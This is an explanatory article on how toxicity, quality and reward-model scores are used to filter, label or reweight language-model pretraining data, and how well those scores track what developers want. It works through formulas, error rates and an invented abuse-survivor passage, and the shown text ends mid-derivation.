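# Outer alignment of classifier scores used to filter and label language-model pretraining data

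## Why training text is scored, and what outer alignment means here

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and developers build one in stages. The first and longest is *pretraining*, in which they run a very large body of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting *base model* can continue almost any document plausibly and has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and programming, but it is not yet an assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because web pages full of questions are common. In the shorter stages that follow, called *post-training*, developers finetune the base model on examples of helpful conversation and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers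 and a training signal rewards the better ones.

Pretraining uses more text than people can read. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection began with 245 billion raw web pages when preparing the data for Beam, its open-weight model. The final training mixture, which also includes source code and scientific documents, came to 23.8 trillion tokens. A crawl of that size contains encyclopaedia articles and court judgments, but also spam, broken page menus, pornography, leaked home addresses and abuse. Developers therefore sort the text with a *scorer*, which is any automatic system that gives a piece of training text a number.

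Most scorers are one of three kinds. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely people are to find a passage abusive or offensive. A quality classifier estimates how closely a passage resembles text that someone has already chosen as good. A reward model estimates how well a passage satisfies a stated human preference.

Developers use the score in three ways. They can discard text on the wrong side of a threshold (*data filtering*). They can keep everything and label each piece according to its score, so that they can prompt the finished model for good text (*conditional training*). Or they can reweight the data so that high-scoring text appears more often during training.

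This sorting is popular, but it is less clear how much of it is worth doing. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared several filtered datasets with unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool gave the lowest loss (a measure of prediction error), 3.37, though it beat the filtered sets only when both the model and the number of training steps were large enough. Reflection found weaker evidence in the same direction. The company sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers. Keeping the top three worked best in its smallest test runs, and keeping the top six worked best in its largest. For Beam, which was bigger than any test model, Reflection kept nine. Both results concern how well a model predicts text for a given amount of computation. Text is also scored for a separate reason, to make models less likely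 to say things people don't want them to say.

### Current practice

Beam is a useful case because Reflection describes how it built the quality score. Its staff hand-wrote a prompt asking a strong language model to decide whether a document is worth keeping. They checked this judge against a small set of documents whose quality was not in doubt and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judge then labelled several hundred thousand documents, and Reflection trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the corpus. The top nine tiers held 45% of the tokens. Within them, Reflection repeated the best text up to about twice, so it used the same score to discard text and to reweight it.

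Reflection also filtered sexual content out of the corpus and scrubbed sensitive personal data from it. It describes this step in one paragraph and gives no method, threshold or error rate. For the quality classifier, it reports three separate measures of agreement and a set of training runs, so outsiders can assess how well the quality score approximates a careful editor's judgment. They can't tell whether the filter for sexual content also removes sex education or a rape survivor's testimony.

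Developers now commonly use classifiers to score the quality of pretraining text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) lists Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers have done so.

### Outer and inner alignment

*Outer alignment* is the match between the objective on which developers train a model and the *target*, meaning what they want from the finished model. In pretraining the objective is a formula. For a text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

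$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to each token after the tokens before it. Training pushes this number down, averaged over the corpus.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, observe that a language model learns to imitate internet text, including text that would violate people's preferences if the model produced it, such as falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that an objective that rewards imitating the training texts is misaligned with what people want unless every text is an example of what an assistant ought to do.

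Suppose that one in a thousand web pages with a given opening goes on to make a threat. The model with the lowest average loss gives the threat a probability of one in a thousand. A model that gave it zero would incur an infinite loss the first time such a page turned up. Some openings also make bad continuations likely. After a hundred lines of careless code, the best prediction is more careless code, even if the user wants it fixed. Better prediction does not solve this problem, because the unwanted output is the correct prediction.

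Korbak argues that feedback from the very start of pretraining tends to work better than feedback confined to supervised finetuning, which counts against relying on post-training to fix a base model before release. The experiments behind this claim are covered later. Outer misalignment is also always relative to a target. Someone who wants a base model purely as a faithful record of what the web contains has no reason to object to the pretraining loss, so the argument against it holds only if the target is the behaviour of the finished assistant.

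*Inner alignment* concerns the next step, from the objective to the model that training produces. A failure is outer if even a perfectly trained model would misbehave, and inner if the objective was right but the model learned something else. For example, a model trained with conditional training might be asked for text with the good label and write something cruel in elegant prose. If the scorer had been giving the good label to elegant cruelty all along, the model learned exactly what the objective specified, and the failure is outer. If every label was right but the model latched on to elegance because most of the good text happened to be elegant, the failure is inner. The output is the same in both cases, so only inspecting the labels can show which failure occurred.

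After filtering, the model is still trained to predict the next token, as in the formula above, but on a corpus that a scorer selected. The scorer therefore becomes part of the objective, and its score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the target. Whether pretraining is outer-aligned then depends a good deal on how closely the score tracks the target.

### From what people want to what the model does

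Several substitutions separate the target from the trained model, and each puts something easier to obtain in place of the thing before it. The easiest way to see them is to follow one awkward passage. This one is invented, though the web has many like it:

> For six years he called me a worthless bitch. When I locked the door he said he would burn the house down. I left in March, and if you are reading this, you can leave too.

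People want a model that does not talk like the man in this passage but can recognise what the writer describes and respond sensibly to someone in her position. The passage is relevant to both goals because it contains language the model should not imitate and shows how that language affects a person.

Someone has to turn those wishes into a question for annotators, and the wording affects the answer. The passage plainly contains abusive language, but many people would say a developer should not remove it from the training data. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two annotators whether a developer should remove each of 500 Common Crawl sentences, and what harm might come from keeping or removing it. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that existing pretraining filters had flagged. The researchers oversampled sentences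 on which automatic systems disagreed, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole web, but it does suggest that whether a filter flags a sentence is quite different from whether the sentence should be removed.

People also differ in their verdicts on the same text. The two annotators agreed on 85% of their verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.46. These figures imply that chance alone would have given about 72% agreement, because most verdicts were "keep". Their reasons also conflicted. For 16 sentences, an annotator's reason to keep the text was that it was first-person testimony, and for 14 the reason to remove it was hate speech or discrimination. A scorer trained on verdicts like these is usually given the yes or no without the reason.

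The scorer learns a statistical association from the verdicts. Slurs are common in text that annotators mark as abusive and rare elsewhere, so a classifier can avoid many errors just by responding to the slur. Distinguishing an abuser's words from a victim's report of them is much harder, and probably few training examples depend on that distinction. A blocklist ignores context. One of the four filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited flags any sentence containing a listed sexual term. Learned classifiers make odder mistakes. Another of the four, a toxicity classifier, flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it.

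The next substitution is a small model for the large one, because running a large language model as judge over trillions of tokens is too expensive. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz describe how this is usually done for quality: a large model grades a sample of pages for educational value, typically from 0 to 5, and developers train a much smaller model to reproduce the grades. The three small classifiers they tested share a 110-million-parameter base model and a window of 512 tokens, a few hundred words. They also gave the large model's grading instructions to human raters, who scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the large model had. Those were documents whose classifier scores rose most after a rewrite in Wikipedia style, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller.

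Reflection's figures show some loss at the same point. They are given as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good document outscores a randomly chosen bad one. Beam's small classifier reached 0.949 when the judge's verdicts defined "good", and 0.913 on the hand-picked set. That set included well-written documents on taboo subjects, so Reflection had considered the general problem. The survivor's passage is a harder case. It is plain, short and personal, with nothing educational in its tone, and it could get a low quality score even if nobody objected to the slur.

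Someone then picks a threshold. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for post-training data, but the mechanics would be the same for pretraining text. The toolkit runs Detoxify, a toxicity classifier that scores text on six dimensions, and uses the highest of the six scores. In its sample configuration, text scoring below 0.1 passes, text scoring above 0.5 is removed, and an optional language-model judge reviews anything in between. For clinical, legal or social-science material, *CuratorKIT* recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2, which avoids many calls to the judge. Suppose the survivor's passage scores 0.8. It is removed without being reviewed by the judge, and raising the lower threshold doesn't change that. Raising the upper threshold past 0.8 would send the passage to the judge, along with every insult that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Harmless text that a scorer flags is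 a *false positive*, and unwanted text that it misses is a *false negative*. Moving a threshold mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

The effect on the model depends on how the developer uses the score. If the developer filters by score, the model trains without the passage, while a threat in polite words might score 0.05 and stay in. If the developer labels the text instead, the model learns from the passage as an example of bad text, so asking for good text later may steer it away from testimony as well as abuse. Reweighting makes the passage rarer in training. One passage has no measurable effect, but the same mistake across millions of similar passages might, and only experiments can show how much.

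A score can therefore fail as a stand-in for the target at any of these steps, and three questions matter most. First, what do scores miss or distort compared with the judgement of people who can read the whole passage? Second, how does a scorer's bias spread, given that its errors fall more heavily on some writers and subjects than on others? Third, how much of that bias survives into the base model's behaviour?

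A *Goodhart effect* is the weakening of the link between a proxy and its target when the proxy is selected for or optimised. The standard cases come from reinforcement learning, where a model rewarded for a high score can drift towards text that no person would have written but that the scorer wrongly rates highly. A filter only chooses among existing texts, so it cannot produce new text that exploits the scorer's errors, but it can still fill a corpus with whatever the scorer overrates.

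## What toxicity, quality and reward scores measure

Which texts a scorer overrates depends on what its score estimates. Most scores are numbers between 0 and 1. Each estimates something narrower than how toxic or how good a text is, and what it estimates depends on the examples the developer used to build the scorer.

### Toxicity

Detoxify, the toxicity classifier in the toolkit example above, is easy to examine because its code and rating scheme are public. Laura Hanu built it at Unitary, a company that works on harmful online content, using comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had released for three public competitions. Korbak and colleagues used one version, *unbiased toxic roberta*, in their pretraining experiments. Unitary made this version by finetuning a language model of about 124 million parameters on Civil Comments, a large collection of reader comments from news sites.

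Up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. The instructions defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion" or give up on sharing your view. The label combines those ratings, and the classifier estimates it from the comment's text. A score of 0.8 therefore means, roughly, that people like those raters would probably call the comment toxic. Because the score measures confidence rather than severity, a crude insult that raters agree is toxic may well outscore a quiet threat that splits them.

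Unitary warns that its Detoxify library will probably give a high score to any comment that contains swearing or insults, whatever its tone, even if the writer is joking at their own expense. The company intends the library for research, for finetuning on carefully built datasets and for helping moderators find harmful content faster. *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article by Detoxify's makers, also describes it as a tool for finding potentially toxic comments. A moderator reviews a flagged comment before deleting it, whereas a pretraining pipeline usually uses the scores without human review.

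*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that Jigsaw trained its scoring service, Perspective API, on forum comments that annotators had checked for profanity, insults, threats and hostility towards identity groups. Some developers build classifiers to imitate Perspective. For example, *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a toxicity classifier built to reproduce Perspective's performance and tested partly by its correlation with Perspective on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. The more closely such a classifier matches Perspective, the more closely its scores reflect how Perspective's annotators judged forum comments.

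Most pretraining text isn't comments, so it makes little sense to ask whether a recipe, a novel or a drug leaflet would make you leave a discussion, but the classifier scores it anyway. Longpre and colleagues ran Perspective over the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources, and it scored books as the most toxic, profane and sexual part. Books also had some of the highest quality scores. Neither result is surprising, since novels contain villains and love affairs, and an editor has usually corrected the sentences.

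Toxicity classifiers can make worse mistakes on older text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran a different RoBERTa-based classifier over books and newspapers that are out of copyright. It gave a score of 0.99 to a violent newspaper report of a drunken man who cut his mother's throat, but also 0.99 to a Bible passage about which meat the Israelites may eat and 0.97 to a French text, mostly in capitals, about an eighteenth-century church bell. The researchers suspect that archaic language raised the Bible passage's score and that capital letters and scanning errors raised the French text's. They picked these examples from the top of the ranking, so the examples show what kinds of mistake the classifier makes but not how often it makes them.

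Medical text probably has the same problem, as the sentence about scraping a wart in the previous section suggests. In online comments, words for body parts appear mostly in insults and sexual remarks, so a classifier trained largely on such comments has had little chance to learn their clinical use.

### Scoring sentences or documents

Since Detoxify's training data were mostly short comments, Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences and scored each one separately. This keeps the inputs similar to the classifier's training data, but each sentence is scored without its context. In the survivor's passage, the sentence telling readers that they can leave too no longer affects the score of "For six years he called me a worthless bitch".

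To filter whole documents, the sentence scores also have to be combined into a document score. Korbak and colleagues averaged them. If the three sentences of the survivor's passage scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01, the average would be 0.40, so the passage would look much less toxic than its first sentence. But averaging also hides isolated abuse. A page with one explicit threat scoring 0.95 and 199 bland sentences scoring 0.01 has an average of about 0.015.

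*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted a document as toxic if a classifier flagged any one of its sentences. This rule catches an isolated threat, but it also makes false alarms more likely in longer documents. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand, independently each time, a 20-sentence web page has a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 5,000-sentence novel has a 99% chance.

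Differences like these make it hard to compare claims about how much of the web is toxic. C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, excludes every page that contained a word on a list of obscene terms. The any-sentence rule still marked 5.75% of its documents as toxic, while a lexicon of offensive terms marked only 0.01% in the same study. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to judge a sample of web pages and classed 2.11% of C4, 3.9% of FineWeb and 4.1% of unfiltered Common Crawl as toxic. Its definition of "toxic" also covers sexual content, ideological harm and illegal activities, and sexual content makes up over half of the Common Crawl figure.

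Word lists can also rate a text as toxic because of its subject rather than its attitude. In *What's In My Big Data?*, the lexicon ranked peS2o, a collection of academic papers, as the most toxic corpus. Presumably many of the papers discuss minority groups or abusive language and therefore contain the listed words.

What a filter removes also depends on its threshold. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, score 0.5 or more on Perspective. The same study filtered its own data at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The 0.05 filter removes a text scoring 0.06, which readers would most likely find harmless if Perspective's scores are accurate probabilities. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9.

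### Quality

Developers usually train a quality classifier without ratings, by teaching it to distinguish a *reference set*, a small body of trusted text, from random pages of the crawl. Crawl pages that the classifier mistakes for reference text then count as high quality. The scores therefore depend on the developer's judgement about which text to trust. Longpre and colleagues list Wikipedia, books and a collection of web text as the reference set for GPT-3, and pages cited by Wikipedia as the reference set for LLaMA.

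Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a classifier estimates in the Apple study *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. In their version, a small embedding model turns each document into 384 numbers. They train a logistic regression on equal numbers of reference and crawl documents, score the crawl, and keep the top-scoring fraction $k$, called the keep fraction.

Write $p_R(x)$ for the probability of a document $x$ in the reference set and $p_C(x)$ for its probability in the crawl. The classifier sees as many documents from one as from the other, so by Bayes' rule the best possible classifier gives

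$$s(x) = \frac{p_R(x)}{p_R(x) + p_C(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_R(x)}{p_C(x)}$$

The score increases with the ratio $r$, so both rank documents in the same order. A document scores high when it is much more common in the reference set than in the crawl, even if it is rare in both.

In an invented example, page A reads like an ordinary encyclopaedia entry and has a probability of 10 units in the reference set and 5 in the crawl. Page B is an odd, densely written physics exercise with a probability of 1 unit in the reference set and 0.05 in the crawl. Page A is ten times as typical of the reference set as page B, but its ratio of reference to crawl probability is 2, which gives a score of 0.67. Page B has a ratio of 20 and a score of 0.95, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 keeps B and drops A.

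A quality classifier's score depends as much on the crawl sample used as counterexamples as on the trusted reference text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tried random web pages as counterexamples, and separately tried only pages that an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which are typically fluent but not very useful. Using these mid-ranked pages improved the models they then trained for French and Spanish. The trusted text was of the same kind in both cases, but "quality" now meant its difference from competent filler rather than from the web at large.

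The ratio also helps explain why specialist writing gets low quality scores. Longpre and colleagues found this for biomedical papers, source code and academic text, using a classifier whose reference set held Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Papers on liver enzymes are rare on the web. If they are even rarer in the reference set, their ratio falls below 1 and they rank below much informal but encyclopaedic prose.

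### Why top-ranked text need not resemble the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether stricter filtering makes a corpus more like the reference set. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring text, varying the fraction they kept. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, generally rose as they kept less text. With a reference set of mathematical web pages, however, accuracy dropped again at the smallest fractions, perhaps because the text had become too specialised.

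They then measured how well each model predicted the reference set itself. As the filters became stricter, the loss fell and then rose for every reference set except ARC-Easy's own questions. It should have kept falling if the filtered corpus had come to resemble the reference set. With OpenOrca (model-written answers to instructions) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web documents), models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

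The ratio accounts for this. Filtering at a threshold $\tau$ gives a corpus with the distribution

$$p_F(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge \tau]\;p_C(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge \tau]}{r(x)}\;p_R(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The right-hand side is the reference distribution with its ordinary documents cut away. The loss of a perfect model of the filtered corpus, measured on the reference set, is $H(p_R) + \mathrm{KL}(p_R \,\|\, p_F)$. The first term is fixed, and the second, the *KL divergence*, is the extra error from predicting reference text with the wrong distribution. Raising $\tau$ removes more of the kinds of text that the reference set shares with the web, and the model becomes worse at them.

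The formula is best read as a guide to the direction of the effect, because taken literally it overstates the size. A hard threshold gives the reference documents it removes a probability of exactly zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Real models never assign exactly zero, so their loss rises but stays finite.

Nait Saada and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they divided KnowledgePile into ten groups using its own quality scores. As the filter got stricter, the loss on the top group fell steadily while the loss on the bottom group rose sharply, and together these trends produce the U. Finetuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top group also improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, whereas finetuning on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

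Filtered text can train a better model than the reference text the filter was supposed to imitate. One experiment used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl as a new reference set, large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. Filtering the crawl again with the new set as the reference, and keeping the top 1%, produced a model with 53.8%. The new reference set was itself filtered web text, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering would also beat a very large library of hand-picked writing.

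Some of what the classifier picks up is unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than RedPajama's, and the classifier gave short texts higher scores. Nait Saada and colleagues restricted the lengths of the OpenOrca documents it trained on, but this didn't remove the bias. It disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the crawl documents. There was no such bias with KnowledgePile as the reference set. They could find the length bias because length is easy to measure. A preference for a certain kind of heading or tone would be harder to spot.

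Turki and colleagues trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and it ranked French pages in nearly the same order as a French classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The rankings may agree because good writing has something in common across languages, or because the trusted sets share formats, such as Wikipedia markup and question-and-answer templates. Turki and colleagues say they can't tell which of the two the classifier detects.

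Nait Saada and colleagues use a stricter test of whether a score measures quality. They call one dataset better conditioned than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. When they shuffled the words in a growing share of documents, training on cleaner text mostly helped models predict dirtier text. The classifier's quality levels showed no such order, and training on text from the middle of its ranking often worked better than training on text from either end. They conclude that these classifiers mainly align the corpus with the benchmarks. Whether that is good depends on the benchmarks, which a later section discusses.

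### Rubrics, judges and reward models

Instead of collecting examples, a developer can have a language model judge text by written instructions (a rubric), as Reflection did for Beam. Turki and colleagues describe the best-known case, FineWeb-Edu, whose developers had Meta's Llama 3 judge the educational quality of web pages. Models trained on the selected tenth of the tokens performed as well as models trained on 350 billion tokens of raw English text. QuRating, another 2024 project, used a language model to compare pairs of passages on several qualities, including educational value and writing style.

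Scores for educational value are low for most everyday uses of language, such as jokes, love letters, arguments, gossip and bedtime stories, because these teach little. An assistant trained on few of them may be less enjoyable to talk to. These scores also don't measure truth. A clear lesson built on a false premise can score high if the judge misses the error, while an accurate bus timetable scores low.

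Some scores are computed by a short piece of code, including two used by Korbak and colleagues. To stop models from leaking confidential information about living people, they counted personal details per character, using pattern rules for things like phone numbers and a model that detects the names of people, places and organisations. But this count doesn't distinguish confidential details from public ones, so it includes the names in a sentence about Marie Curie in Paris as well as a stranger's home address. For programming, they counted departures from PEP8, the official style guide for Python. Code that follows PEP8 gets a perfect score even if it has a serious bug, such as deleting the wrong file.

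Reward models start from comparisons. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developer fits a number $R$ to each answer so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Only differences in $R$ are meaningful. If $R(A)$ is 2 higher than $R(B)$, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. But a web page usually has no request and no competing answer. Its reward score measures roughly how well it would do as an answer, which is an odd criterion for a court judgment, a diary or half a novel.

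A rubric's wording can change scores a lot. The rubric Arnett and colleagues wrote for their old books and newspapers grades four kinds of prejudice, plus violence, from 0 to 3 each. Text that mentions violence or stereotypes objectively gets 0, and a 3 requires overt hatred or a call to violence. Their human annotators did not count slurs in themselves. The survivor's passage should get 0 on this rubric, whereas a comment classifier would probably score it higher because of the insult in its first sentence.

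The judge may not follow the rubric, however. All the language models Arnett and colleagues tried were quick to raise the violence grade for any violent event. Claude 3 Haiku often gave 3s where the human annotators hadn't, and GPT-3.5 tended to grade too leniently. Llama 3.1's grades were closest to the human annotators'. But the comparison used only about fifteen human-graded passages, so a larger sample could easily change the ranking of judges.

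### What a better scorer costs

Llama 3.1 then graded two million passages, and Arnett and colleagues trained a small classifier called Celadon on a subset of them. On one high-end graphics processor, Llama took 205 minutes to grade 100,000 texts and Celadon took 5. At those speeds, grading the 245 billion raw pages that Reflection started from would take one processor over 900 years with Llama and about 23 with Celadon. Developers spread the work across many processors and discard many pages before scoring, but Llama would still need about 40 times as much processor time as Celadon.

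Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report the same trade-off at Anthropic. To remove text that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, they compared several scorers. One was a prompt asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a large and expensive model, to flag text that broke written rules. Another was a much smaller model finetuned on labelled examples. The scorers that needed the least compute counted word pairs or looked for names from a list.

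They compared the scorers by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and *recall* (the share of harmful documents that are flagged) into one number with a maximum of 1. The large model got 0.96 and the small one 0.94, so by this measure the small model looks almost as good. They used the small one because running the large model over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute.

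But Chen and colleagues had no labelled set of real web pages to test on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the test documents. It answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless documents and weapons-related questions to produce the harmful ones. The ranking didn't hold up when they trained models on filtered corpora. Adding the large model as a second filtering step after the small one didn't help, and a model trained on the resulting data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A gap of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic text is therefore weak evidence about which scorer to use on a crawl.

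### Rare targets and false alarms

Accuracy is a poor measure of a scorer when the trait it detects is rare. Celadon was 98.5% accurate on prejudice against disabled people, but 97.9% of the texts in the training data had a grade of 0 for it, so a program that always answered 0 would have done almost as well. Arnett and colleagues point this out and report a weighted accuracy that adjusts for the imbalance, which was about 70% for that category.

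When unwanted documents are rare, most of what a filter removes can be harmless. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 1%, or 10,000, are unwanted. A scorer flags 90% of the unwanted documents and 5% of the harmless ones. The filter then removes 9,000 unwanted documents and 49,500 harmless ones, so about 85% of the documents it removes are harmless.

The filter still reduces the share of unwanted documents, from 1% of the original text to about 0.1% of the remaining text. Whether the loss of harmless documents is acceptable depends on how much text the developer can spare, and on whether the losses are spread evenly or concentrated among certain subjects and writers.

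How bad the ratio is depends mostly on how common the unwanted text is. The results below use the same scorer and the figures for unfiltered Common Crawl from *Towards Safer Pretraining*.

| Unwanted text | Unwanted documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Share of removals that are unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% (ideological harm only) | 2,160 | 49,880 | 4% |
| 1% (the example) | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
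| 4.1% (all categories) | 36,900 | 47,950 | 43% |

This may not show up at all on a test set. The scorer in the example has an F1 of 0.92 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, but the same scorer has an F1 of 0.26 on the corpus with 1% unwanted text.

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) describe a scorer from the company Cohere. They wrote a few hateful sentences and used a language model to estimate how likely each was to follow the opening of a given web page. A page that made such a sentence likely got a high score. Eleven of their colleagues then read samples of the pages. Of the sampled pages marked for removal, 9.43% were harmful, 83.16% were harmless, and 5.86% either explained a sensitive subject or argued against hateful views. Of those marked to keep, 0.66% were harmful.

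The description suggests that the pages proposed for removal were the top tenth by score. If so, about 1.5% of all pages were harmful and the method caught roughly 60% of them. The final threshold removed only 3.7% of the data.

In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only 1,000 unwanted documents to the 58,500 already removed, so most removals would still be false alarms. At 90% recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the removals to be correct.

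## Discarding, labelling and reweighting text by its score

A filter with the error rates in the example above discards more than five harmless documents for every unwanted one. A developer who finds that too wasteful can keep all the text and use the score to change how the model learns from it. Korbak and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in 2023, and several later systems build on their comparison. The idea of steering a model with labels comes from older research on controllable text generation, but Korbak and colleagues tied the labels to preference scores and used them from the start of pretraining.

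### The training objectives

Korbak and colleagues cut each document $x$ into segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A scorer gives each segment a score $R(x^i)$, where higher is better. For toxicity, $R$ is minus the probability from Detoxify, so a sentence with a toxicity probability of 0.9 has $R = -0.9$. Each method below is a loss that training minimizes.

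*Maximum likelihood* is ordinary pretraining:

$$L_{\text{ML}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Here $x^{<i}$ is all the text before segment $i$. This is the pretraining loss from the first section with the tokens grouped into segments. The score doesn't appear in it, so an insult gets the same weight as a recipe of the same length.

*Filtering* keeps that loss but sets it to zero for any document whose average score is at or below a threshold $t$:

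$$L_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} L_{\text{ML}}(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model learns nothing from a discarded document. Korbak and colleagues kept the number of training tokens fixed, so they trained their filtered models on the remaining documents several times.

*Conditional training* puts a *control token*, a special token that carries a label, in front of each segment:

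$$L_{\text{cond}}(x) = -\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

The label $c^i$ is "good" if $R(x^i) \ge t$ and "bad" otherwise. The model learns to predict both the labels and the text given the labels. To use the model, a developer starts the text with the good label and lets the model continue. Korbak and colleagues found that a label on every segment worked much better than a single label on the whole document.

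*Unlikelihood training* uses the ordinary loss for good segments and pushes the model away from the bad ones:

$$L_{\text{unl}}(x) = -\sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \le t} \sum_{j} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\right)$$

where $x^i_j$ is the $j$-th token of segment $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If the model gives a token of a bad segment a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 the penalty is only 0.01. The penalty falls on every token in the segment, so a sentence that contains one slur also teaches the model to avoid "for", "he" and "me" in that position.

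*Reward-weighted regression* multiplies each segment's loss by a weight that grows with its score:

$$L_{\text{RWR}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{R(x^i)/\beta} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

A small $\beta$ makes the weights differ sharply, and a large one makes them nearly equal.

*Advantage-weighted regression* compares the score with what the model expected. An extra output of the model, $V$, guesses at each token what score the segment will end up with, and the weight depends on the difference $A^i_j = R(x^i) - V(x^i_j)$:

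$$L_{\text{AWR}}(x) = -\alpha \sum_{i,j} e^{A^i_j/\beta} \log p_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \left(V(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\right)^2$$

The squared term trains the guess. Suppose a sentence begins with an insult and the guess drops to $-0.8$, but the insult turns out to be a joke and the sentence scores $-0.1$. The advantage is 0.7, and with $\beta = 1$ the token at that point gets a weight of about 2. Tokens in a bland sentence that scores as expected get a weight of about 1.

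These methods treat the survivor's passage very differently. The table uses the invented toxicity scores from the previous section and the settings that Korbak and colleagues chose for toxicity. It leaves out advantage-weighted regression because its weights depend on the model's estimates.

| Method | "For six years he called me…" (0.9) | "When I locked the door…" (0.3) | "I left in March…" (0.01) |
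|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | weight 1 | weight 1 | weight 1 |
| Filtering | removed | removed | removed |
| Conditional training | bad label | bad label | bad label |
| Unlikelihood | trained against | trained against | trained against |
| Reward-weighted regression | weight 0.41 | weight 0.74 | weight 0.99 |

The last sentence gets the bad label even though Detoxify would give it a 99% chance of being harmless. A sentence got the good label only if it scored 0.00056 or less, so the bad label in these experiments covered a lot of text that nobody would call toxic.

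The weights in the last row are mild by comparison. With $\beta = 1$, even a sentence with the maximum toxicity score of 1 keeps 37% of the weight of a sentence that scores 0. For personal information, Korbak and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10, and the score was minus the number of personal details per character. A 50-character sentence containing one phone number then has $R = -0.02$ and a weight of 0.998, so the loss is almost identical to that of ordinary pretraining.

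### When filtering and labelling give the same result

With a perfect model and one label per document, filtering and conditional training produce the same output, even though filtering removes text and conditional training keeps it.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of document $x$ in the corpus. A document gets the good label if $R(x) \ge t$, and $G$ is the share of the corpus that gets it. Filtering at the same threshold works as in the previous section: it removes every other document and divides the probabilities of the rest by $G$. A perfect model of the filtered corpus reproduces the resulting distribution, $p_F(x)$. A perfect model of the labelled corpus learns how labels and documents occur together. When a developer asks it for text with the good label, Bayes' rule gives

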